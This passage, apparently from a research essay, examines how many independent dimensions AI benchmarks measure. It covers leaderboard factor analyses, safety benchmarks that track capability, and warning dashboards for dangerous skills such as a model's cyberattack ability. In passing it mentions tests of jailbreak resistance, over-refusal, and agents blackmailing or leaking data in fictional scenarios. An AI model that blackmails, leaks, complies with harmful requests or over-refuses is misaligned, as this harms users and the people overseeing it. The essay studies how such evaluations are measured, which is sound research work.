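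Smola illustrates the choice with seven imaginary benchmarks: three near-identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other, and the average correlates at 0.7 with each of its two parts. Choosing a chemistry test adds 1 for itself and 0.95 for each of the other two chemistry tests, or 2.9 in all. The average then adds about 2.4. The outlier adds only 1, so a set of two leaves it out. A method that picks the benchmark with the most new information would take the outlier second, because it doesn't correlate with the chemistry test.

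On the real matrices, benchmark sets chosen in the first way predicted the remaining scores best wherever there were enough data to estimate the correlations. Predicting those scores is the right aim for saving money on evaluation. It is less suited to warning of dangerous skills, because the method will pick a test of a rare and dangerous skill that correlates with nothing else among the last.

Smola also found that the number of dimensions a small set of benchmarks has to cover varies considerably between collections. Two components explain 90% of the variance in 57 MMLU subjects. It takes six to explain as much in 56 tests of text-embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers), and eight in 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. An earlier version of the BenchPress matrix had too few shared scores for reliable correlations.

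### One leaderboard, two tests of redundancy

BenchPress combines scores from many sources, while Zhu used a single leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. Zhu asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything that tests of knowledge and reasoning miss. Four benchmarks covered such work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line), and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

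The leaderboard listed 548 configurations on July 6, 2026. Zhu kept the 421 that had enough scores and based the main results on the 96 that had all twelve scores. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, supported |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | 50.5% and 14.9 points, partly supported |
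| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor passes parallel analysis after the date adjustment | None did, not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Supported with linear methods |

The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance, but adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop fell just short of the 15-point threshold for Zhu's hypothesis, which Zhu reports as failed. The miss means little in itself, because the drop was 24.1 points with one row per base model and 16.5 points for the 58 configurations with known training compute. Zhu had also set the threshold after misreading Kearns's results on model size. It is reasonable to conclude that release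 date accounts for some of the dominant factor, and that 96 configurations are too few to estimate how much.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. If one extracts three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks load mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01 (a loading can exceed 1 when factors correlate). But so do Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and AA-Omniscience (0.69), a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers. Both load more heavily than the two customer-service tests, so "economic" is a poor name even for this factor.

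In the prediction test mentioned earlier, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu estimated the factors without using the configurations to be predicted. A plain average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden benchmark, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, about a sixth, on scores with a variance of 1 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

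The comparison is with a plain average, not the first factor, which alone explained only 11%. Rotation had probably spread general ability across all three factors, so no single factor could represent it.

The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups and predict an average for each group. With three factors instead of one index, the mean squared error rose by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting, and predictions got worse for all four benchmarks. The tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even with the single index. They split on one factor at a time, so they have trouble capturing a general ability that runs across three correlated factors, and they had only 96 rows of data to learn from. The reversal is probably due to the weakness of trees on small datasets rather than evidence against the extra factors.

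The gain isn't specific to economic work either. With linear methods, the eight other benchmarks improved by 0.048 on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. The test therefore shows that the twelve scores contain more information than a single index captures, but not that the economic benchmarks as a group add something the other eight lack. Testing that would require hiding all four at once, which Zhu did not do.

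Predictions that are accurate overall can still be far off for particular models. Three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval, so the typical error was about 0.35 standard deviations. Grok 4.3 in its non-reasoning mode did 1.14 standard deviations better than predicted, more than three times the typical error, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much worse than predicted.

### What remains after general capability

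Misses like these could be noise or follow a pattern. Epoch AI looked for a pattern in the data behind its capabilities index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The second component, after the general one, was "Claudiness", which separates Claude models from others. These are its largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by agents | 0.42 |
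| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

In a parallel analysis, the component was only borderline larger than chance would produce, and all later components were small enough to be noise. Epoch AI still takes the component seriously because it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, and considers it mild evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

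The BenchPress matrix offers a partial check. Four of the five models with the highest values on its second factor are also Claude models, and GPT-5.4 is among the five lowest. The factor doesn't follow overall strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5. Competition mathematics is again at the opposite end from Claude. But the benchmarks at the Claude end mostly involve coding and long documents, and tests of web-searching agents are at the other end, so the factor does not fit a general talent for agentic work.

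Both analyses separate Claude from other models, but they differ on which skills set it apart. They also aren't fully independent, because both rely on public scores and use estimates for missing ones. The Claude models at the top of both lists date from 2024 and 2025, although the BenchPress matrix includes several from 2026. The contrast may therefore reflect one period of Anthropic's work, or the benchmarks testers were running at the time, more than Claude in general.

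### Why a small component can carry an important change

A component's share of the variance depends on how many models and benchmarks it affects. If 100 models are scored on 40 benchmarks, each standardised to a variance of 1, the squared deviations add up to 4,000. If one new model scores three standard deviations above the mean on three cyberattack benchmarks and is average on the rest, it contributes 3 × 3² = 27, or about 0.7%. The average component holds 2.5%, so any of the usual rules would discard a component this small as noise. The model's average over all 40 benchmarks would be less than a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean.

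The same jump is obvious in the scores on the three cyberattack benchmarks. If benchmarks correlate at 0.73 through a single factor, that factor predicts each score with a typical error of √0.27, or 0.52 standard deviations. The new model would be almost six typical errors above its predicted score on all three. But testers who ran only five general probes and estimated the other scores from them would miss the jump, because their estimates for the cyberattack benchmarks would be average.

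Variance also describes only how past models differed, so no factor can represent an ability that no model has yet. Pooled measures of accuracy barely reflect benchmarks with few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept benchmarks with as few as eight scores, or 0.3% of their data, so BenchPress could predict such a benchmark badly without visibly changing its overall median error.

Predictions can still help with warnings if testers also run the benchmark and compare the actual score with the prediction. With a 90% interval 27 points wide, a score has to miss its prediction by about 13 points before it looks unusual. The interval narrows as results accumulate. In one test of BenchPress, the 80% interval shrank from 32 to 23 points as the number of models with known scores on a benchmark rose from 5 to 20. A surprising score on a benchmark for a dangerous capability is therefore hardest to recognise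 when the benchmark is new and has few results.

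## Do tests of safety and dangerous capabilities add further dimensions?

Some of these tests add further dimensions. Scores on tests of what models know or can do, even when the knowledge is hazardous, mostly track general capability, while scores on tests of how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests, track it less closely. But the behavioural tests also correlate only weakly with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of what they add is noise.

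### Correlating safety scores with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They scored 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks and used each model's value on the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as its capability score.

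They then ran the models on a wide range of safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score. They did the same for 27 base models. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
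| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 | 0.31 |
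| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.93 |

For chat models, ETHICS correlates with the capability score about as strongly as MMLU does (0.83), even though MMLU is one of the twelve benchmarks used to compute that score. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS result just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are strongly correlated with general capability. The weaker correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.6.

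The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues used the same MMLU questions to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. One was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which correlated with accuracy at 0.96. The other, a direct measure of calibration error, correlated at only 0.20 (both were reversed so that higher is better). The Brier score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score before reversal is 0.24, which is worse than the second model's 0.09.

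### A redundant test can still be the right one to watch

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its correlations with capability are negative only because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores. Without the reversal, they would be +0.88 for biology, +0.81 for chemistry and +0.86 for cybersecurity. Reversing a score doesn't change how much information it shares with another, so WMDP is at least as redundant as ETHICS.

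A redundant test can still be worth running. Other scores already contain most of its information, but that doesn't make the information less important. Although capability accounts for about 77% of the variance in the chat models' biology rankings, someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can tell people about pathogens, and a general capability index doesn't measure that directly.

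The high correlation between WMDP accuracy and the general score comes from ordinary public models. If a developer deliberately removed hazardous knowledge from a model, its WMDP accuracy would fall while its general score might hardly change. The correlation also may not extend to other biology tests, such as tests of practical help with laboratory work.

Knowing how to do harm is also different from being willing to help someone do it. Ren and colleagues measured how often direct requests for help with biological or chemical weapons failed. Among chat models, this failure rate had a correlation of only −0.09 with capability. A dashboard that includes both this test and WMDP therefore measures two different things, although both tests concern biological and chemical weapons.

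### Safety training loosens the link with capability

Some of the extra dimensions may come from differences in how developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Base models have not had the usual refusal training, and their resistance to human-written jailbreaks tends to fall as capability rises (correlation −0.79), probably because more capable models give more usable answers. The correlation is only −0.31 among chat models, perhaps because developers train them to refuse in different ways and to different degrees, which adds variation unrelated to capability. If so, the extra dimensions could shrink if developers all adopted similar training.

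The behavioural tests don't form a single safety dimension, though. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* to compare nine benchmarks whose scores would not automatically rise as models became more capable. Many had very low correlations with one another, and only the three jailbreak tests were clearly correlated.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern in newer data. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as tests of each kind correlated among themselves. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests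 of the same kind. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

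### Are refusal and over-refusal separate dimensions?

Desai and colleagues also hid 20% of the individual answers for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them in two ways, with a single ability per model and with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability tests of the same kind and by 0.032 for safety tests of the same kind. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal).

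Desai and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate traits. But models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and a single trait, caution, could explain that, because a more cautious model refuses more of everything. The single-ability method can't represent this inverse relation, since it assumes that a model with more of the ability does better on both tests. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for over-refusal. The 0.062 may therefore be weaker evidence for a second dimension than it appears. Running both tests is still useful, because only the two together can show whether a model has become more cautious or better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

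The scoring method also separates some safety tests from the rest. Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between pairs of benchmarks from their design. Using a language model to judge both benchmarks was a strong predictor (coefficient 0.53), and after accounting for this, testing the same concept had no positive effect (−0.06). An apparent safety dimension may therefore partly reflect how AI judges score answers.

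### Agents and unstable correlations

Similar problems affect tests of agents. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores, and compared it with three other outcomes. They later added more models for two of these outcomes.

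| Outcome | Correlation with capability, 20 or 21 models | With 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | 0.60 | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Capability clearly predicts success at tasks, but its relation to safe behaviour is uncertain. The intervals for both changes in the table include zero, so the larger samples don't show whether either change is real.

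Small samples can suggest a trade-off that isn't there. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour on the R-Judge benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 with avoiding harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

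A model may also score well on safety because it is incompetent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the highest safety score, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, the same model labelled only 4% of the harmless records as safe. Labelling every record "unsafe" would give a headline score of 0.69 on R-Judge, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

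The best evidence for a separate safety dimension in this study is that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test correlated at 0.72 after adjustment for capability (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, as do the three jailbreak tests that agreed in the *Safetywashing* data. Compliance with harmful requests is therefore a plausible extra dimension, though much narrower than "safety".

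### Long tasks and the general index

METR's time horizon is closer to a test of autonomy, since it measures how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that it can be treated as an ability score expressed in human working time, so it gives each model one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

The index and the time horizon follow each other closely. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the index roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. The website Aigazine reported an R² of 0.92 (a correlation of 0.96) from Epoch AI, compared with an earlier R² of 0.85 from Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI's rank correlations between the index and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found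 an R² above 0.99, but it used Anthropic's own version of the index.

Even with a fit this good, a model's time horizon can differ considerably from the prediction. Suppose the time horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of three doublings. With an R² of 0.92, the typical error is √0.08 × 3, or 0.85 doublings, which is a factor of 1.8. An agent with an actual horizon of 40 hours might therefore be predicted to have one of 22 hours.

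The fit is also limited to certain kinds of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain it examined, but levels and speeds differed greatly. In March 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a browser were about 50 times shorter than in other domains. The horizon for competition mathematics doubled about every three months, and the one for Tesla's self-driving system about every 20 months. At those rates, the mathematics horizon would grow about a hundredfold in the time the self-driving horizon took to double. Their logarithms would still be perfectly correlated over time, so a high correlation doesn't show when each will reach a dangerous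 level.

A general index can at least estimate a model's ability when the direct test becomes too easy. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although the longest task in METR's set was 30 hours. But like any score predicted from other scores, this estimate can't show whether a model is unusually good or bad at long tasks.

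### Would a general index have caught Mythos?

On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months. If the jump had been confined to cybersecurity, a general index would barely have moved, as in the earlier example of a model that excels on three benchmarks out of forty.

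But Mythos Preview's general capability seems to have improved too. Anthropic's system card for the model reports an "upward bend" in its version of the general index, although the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that was rising by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The interval for the cybersecurity estimate, 3 to 13 months, includes that figure, so these results don't establish that hacking ability jumped more than general capability did.

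So Anthropic's general index alone would probably have raised an alarm, but it would not have shown that the model had become much better at exploiting software flaws. Most of the benchmarks in the index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card. People outside Anthropic had less information. Benjamin Todd noted that Epoch AI had not published an official score for the model and that some outside analysts considered it on trend.

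Cybersecurity tests could have missed the jump too. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, an older benchmark, solving every challenge Anthropic ran from it. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.5 looked about as good partly because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and partly because some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the gap. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AISI, describes "continued improvement" on hacking puzzles but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

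It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's index mostly test exploitation, and there was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, which is heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

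## When does one more correlated benchmark count as another warning?

A further benchmark counts as another warning if its errors are independent of those of the benchmarks already on the dashboard. Its scores can still correlate closely with theirs, because accurate measurements of the same thing agree. But a table of scores doesn't show the errors separately.

### Two dashboards with the same correlations

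Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of three parts:

score = true capability + shared error + specific part.

Shared error moves a model's scores on every benchmark in the same direction. Leaked questions could cause it, as could an AI judge that marks many benchmarks and favours a certain style. The specific part belongs to one benchmark, and here we can treat it as noise. If the parts are uncorrelated and have variances t, c and s that add up to 1, two benchmarks have only the first two parts in common, and their correlation is

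r = t + c.

The correlation matrix contains only this sum, so every way of dividing r between t and c fits the data equally well. If the shared error affected some benchmarks more than others, it might appear as a separate factor, but the loadings wouldn't show that the factor was error.

Now take two dashboards of forty benchmarks, all correlated at 0.73. On the accurate dashboard, all the shared variance is true capability (t = 0.73, c = 0). On the flawed one, half of it is shared error (t = c = 0.365). Averaging K benchmarks shrinks only the specific part, so the squared correlation between the average and the true capability is

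t / (t + c + s/K).

| Benchmarks averaged | Accurate dashboard | Flawed dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The average of all forty benchmarks is an almost perfect measure of capability on the accurate dashboard, but on the flawed one half of its variance comes from something other than capability. The two dashboards have identical correlation matrices, so they also have the same eigenvalues, factor counts and effective numbers calculated from them. Adding benchmarks makes the average steadier on both, but on the flawed dashboard it settles on the wrong value.

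### Different capabilities and independent checks

A dashboard therefore needs two counts, one of the different capabilities it covers and one of the independent checks on each. We can calculate both with the earlier formulas for effective numbers, using the true parts of the scores for the first count and the errors for the second.

We can count capabilities by taking the participation ratio of the benchmarks' true parts. If each pair of true parts has correlation a, the count for K benchmarks is K / (1 + (K − 1)a²). In this example, all forty benchmarks measure the same capability, so a is 1 and the count is 1 for both dashboards.

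For the checks, we need the correlation between errors. The error in a score is everything except the true capability, so its variance is c + s, of which c is common to all benchmarks. The errors therefore correlate at

e = c / (c + s),

and the average is as accurate as the average of K / (1 + (K − 1)e) benchmarks with independent errors. On the accurate dashboard e is 0, which gives forty checks. On the flawed one e is 0.365 / 0.635, or 0.57, which gives only 1.7.

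| What the forty benchmarks measure | Errors | Capabilities covered | Checks on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability | Independent | 1 | 40 |
| One capability | Correlated at 0.57 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Eight unrelated capabilities, five benchmarks each | Independent | 8 | 5 |
| Forty unrelated capabilities | Independent | 40 | 1 |

High correlation between the true parts of benchmark scores reduces coverage, but only correlated errors reduce the number of checks. The forty unrelated benchmarks would have the highest participation ratio, the measure *BenchScope* uses, yet if one of them were faulty, comparing it with the others would not reveal the fault. Removing highly correlated benchmarks from the eight-capability dashboard until one remained per capability would preserve coverage but eliminate four of the five checks on each capability.

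Correlated errors also make false alarms more likely to coincide. If two benchmarks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm 0.25% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.57, this happens about 1.5% of the time, or six times as often.

### Ten thresholds on one scale

Alarms that go off on different dates can look more independent than they are. Suppose a single capability rises by one point a month, and ten benchmarks of increasing difficulty trigger alarms when it is 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 points above today's level. An alarm will then go off every three months for two and a half years. A warning scheme that moves to a higher level after three alarms will do so in the ninth month, even though the capability has only kept rising at the same rate.

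These ten benchmarks cross their thresholds in order of difficulty, easiest first, so if you know how many have crossed, you also know which ones. They can therefore produce only eleven different patterns, compared with 1,024 for ten independent yes-or-no indicators.

The extra benchmarks do give finer timing. A single threshold shows only whether the capability is above or below one level, while ten locate it to within three points over most of the range. They also show changes of pace, since the gap between alarms would shrink from three months to six weeks if progress doubled in speed. Evaluators also need harder benchmarks once models saturate the easier ones, as Claude Mythos Preview did with Cybench. And the thresholds may require different responses, for example if one corresponds to helping a novice and another to carrying out an entire attack.

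Ten benchmarks crossing their thresholds do not provide ten separate reasons to believe that the capability is rising, because one error can affect them all. If a shared error added six points to every measurement, all ten alarms would come six months early, still in the right order and three months apart. A hard benchmark crossing its threshold before an easier one would be more informative, because it could mean that the model has an unusual strength or that the questions had leaked.

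### Several traits, several methods

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it. Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share a trait or because they share a method. To separate these causes, a researcher measures several traits by each of several methods and compares the correlations. Measures of the same trait should correlate even when the methods are very different, and they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that use the same method.

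One of their examples uses data from 1934, in which students judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The judgements correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, averaging 0.70. By the formula for equal correlations, a first component would explain at least 78% of the variance, about as much as in many studies of language models. But when a word-association test measured the same traits, its results correlated with the matching judgements at only 0.10 to 0.16. These figures are low partly because the association test was unreliable, but correcting both measures for unreliability raises them only to between 0.18 and 0.28. Most of what the judgements had in common was probably a halo effect, in which students gave classmates they liked high ratings on every trait.

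Another example concerns knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, which researchers tested with both verbal and pictorial questions.

| What the two sets of scores share | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Question form only | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| Subject only | 0.61 and 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.49 and 0.45 |

Sharing a question form adds about 0.17 to the correlation, and sharing a subject adds about 0.09. The remaining 0.47 is harder to interpret. It could come from a general competence that people acquire in workshops, from the multiple-choice answers that all four tests used, or from differences in motivation and test-taking practice. Campbell and Fiske conclude that a general factor like this remains "uninterpretable" until researchers add methods that differ more and traits that are more independent.

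Applying the design to the forty benchmarks could distinguish the two dashboards if the shared error came from the method. If testers measured the same capability with a second method whose error was unrelated to the first's, scores from the two methods would still correlate at 0.73 if all the shared variance were capability, but at only 0.365 if half of it were method error. The comparison would not detect errors common to both methods.

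Desai and colleagues adapted this design to their collection of existing AI benchmarks, which don't cover every concept in every format. Scores for racial and gender bias from one benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. They also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers marked by an AI judge. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests marked by an AI judge.

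This is good evidence of shared method error in safety tests, but weaker evidence for capability tests. Multiple-choice tests and tests with an answer key did not separate cleanly, so most of the format effect seems to come from AI judges, though Wu and colleagues did find an effect of question format among capability tests. Desai and colleagues ran every benchmark with the same procedure, using single questions and no worked examples, so they couldn't detect errors that this procedure causes.

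### Field results and experiments

An outside criterion measures the capability without relying on benchmarks, for example by how well models do at real work. Suppose half of the variance in such a measure is true capability and the rest is unrelated noise. The average of the forty benchmarks would then correlate with it at 0.70 on the accurate dashboard and at 0.50 on the flawed one. A study that measured a correlation of 0.70 would need about forty unrelated models to rule out 0.50 at the usual 95% level, which is more than most studies of field performance could find.

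Predicting one benchmark from others is no substitute for checking them against an external criterion, because errors the benchmarks share improve the prediction as much as true capability does. Zhu acknowledges not having such a criterion for the four economic benchmarks. The tests of BenchPress have the same limit, because BenchPress would predict scores equally well on the accurate and flawed dashboards.

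Outside criteria also have faults. People's votes determine the ratings on Chatbot Arena, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers had distorted comparisons there. The number of software flaws that people find with a model's help depends partly on how hard they search.

Experiments can be more decisive because they change a suspected error without changing the capability. If leaked questions caused the shared error on the flawed dashboard, rewriting the questions on half of the benchmarks would lower the correlation between a rewritten benchmark and an original one from 0.73 to about 0.46. The same rewrite would not change the correlation on the accurate dashboard.

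The equal-preparation experiment by Zhang and colleagues was a test of this kind, and benchmarks agreed more once the models were equally prepared. If unequal preparation had been a large shared error, removing it should have made benchmarks agree less, so it had mostly affected each benchmark separately. This makes an error shared across benchmarks less likely for small models on ordinary tests, but the experiment didn't cover agent tasks or the strongest models.

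### How many independent climate models are there?

Climate scientists can measure correlated errors directly by comparing their models' results with observations. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined 24 climate models that contributed to international climate assessments. In this analogy, climate models correspond to benchmarks, since both are imperfect instruments, and places on the globe correspond to the AI models that benchmarks measure.

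Researchers compared climate models' simulations of 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind. At each point on a grid, they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided the difference by the observed standard deviation. They then correlated the resulting error maps for every pair of models. For most quantities, the average correlation was between 0.2 and 0.6, so the models tended to be wrong in the same places and in the same direction.

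Pennell and Reichler then calculated the participation ratio of these correlations, by which the 24 models counted as only three or four independent ones. When they removed the error pattern common to all the models, the number rose to 7.5, or to 9 with another method. The figure of three or four is more relevant to how much averaging reduces error, because averaging cannot remove the common pattern.

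Shared authorship explained little of the overlap in the climate models' errors. Nine pairs of models had clearly related errors, and each pair came from the same research centre or shared computer code. But leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Even models from separate centres use similar resolutions and numerical methods, which Pennell and Reichler consider a plausible cause of the overlap. Benchmarks by different authors could likewise share errors if they all test language models in much the same way.

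*BenchScope* applies the same formula to scores, whereas Pennell and Reichler applied it to errors. If they had correlated the simulated climates themselves, the effective number for temperature would have been close to 1, mainly because all 24 models correctly have warm tropics and cold poles. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) criticises measures of independence based only on differences between models' outputs, since they discount models that agree because they are all accurate.

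Annan and Hargreaves also object to effective numbers based on errors. The models' estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled range from 2.1 to 4.4 °C. If eight of the estimates were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight would miss on the same side would be 1 in 128. The range would then be a 99% confidence interval, which they find implausible given the limitations that all climate models share. With three or four independent estimates, the same argument gives 75% to 88%. But it still assumes that the errors centre on zero, and an effective number, which describes how much averaging reduces scatter, can't show that the average is right.

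### Best performance and reliability

Benchmarks share at least one assumption that could make a whole dashboard misleading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that standard benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how reliably it does so. Many benchmarks give a model one try at each question, and some count a success if any of several tries is correct, but few measure whether the model would succeed every time.

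The test has 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The gap between best-case and consistent scores was much larger for some other models. Among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, best-case scores ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while consistent scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

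A dashboard of best-case scores could therefore show two models as equal on every benchmark even when one fails far more often. The size of the gap on this exam isn't typical, though, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam also uses single questions, so it doesn't measure how reliable agents are.

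Best-case scoring is an error for some dangers but not others. The best case is the right measure if someone can try repeatedly and needs only one working cyberattack. But if an agent must complete fifty steps in a row without a mistake, a 97% success rate per step gives it only a 22% chance of finishing. Best-case benchmarks would then produce a warning too early, and adding more of them would not correct the error.

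### When agreement is strong evidence

Agreement between imperfect benchmarks can still be informative. Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that, by the law of large numbers, many separate measurements should give a better estimate of a capability even if each benchmark has problems. This is true when the problems differ, for example when two tests have mistakes in separate answer keys.

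Weak tests can add up to a strong warning if their errors are independent. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that one model in a hundred is dangerous. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by three, so a single alarm raises the probability from 1% to only 3%. If five such tests have independent errors and all raise an alarm, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability is 71%. If the five tests always make the same errors, the probability stays at 3%.

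The condition that matters is what Annan and Hargreaves call conditional independence. For two results A and B and a true state S, it is

P(A | B and S) = P(A | S).

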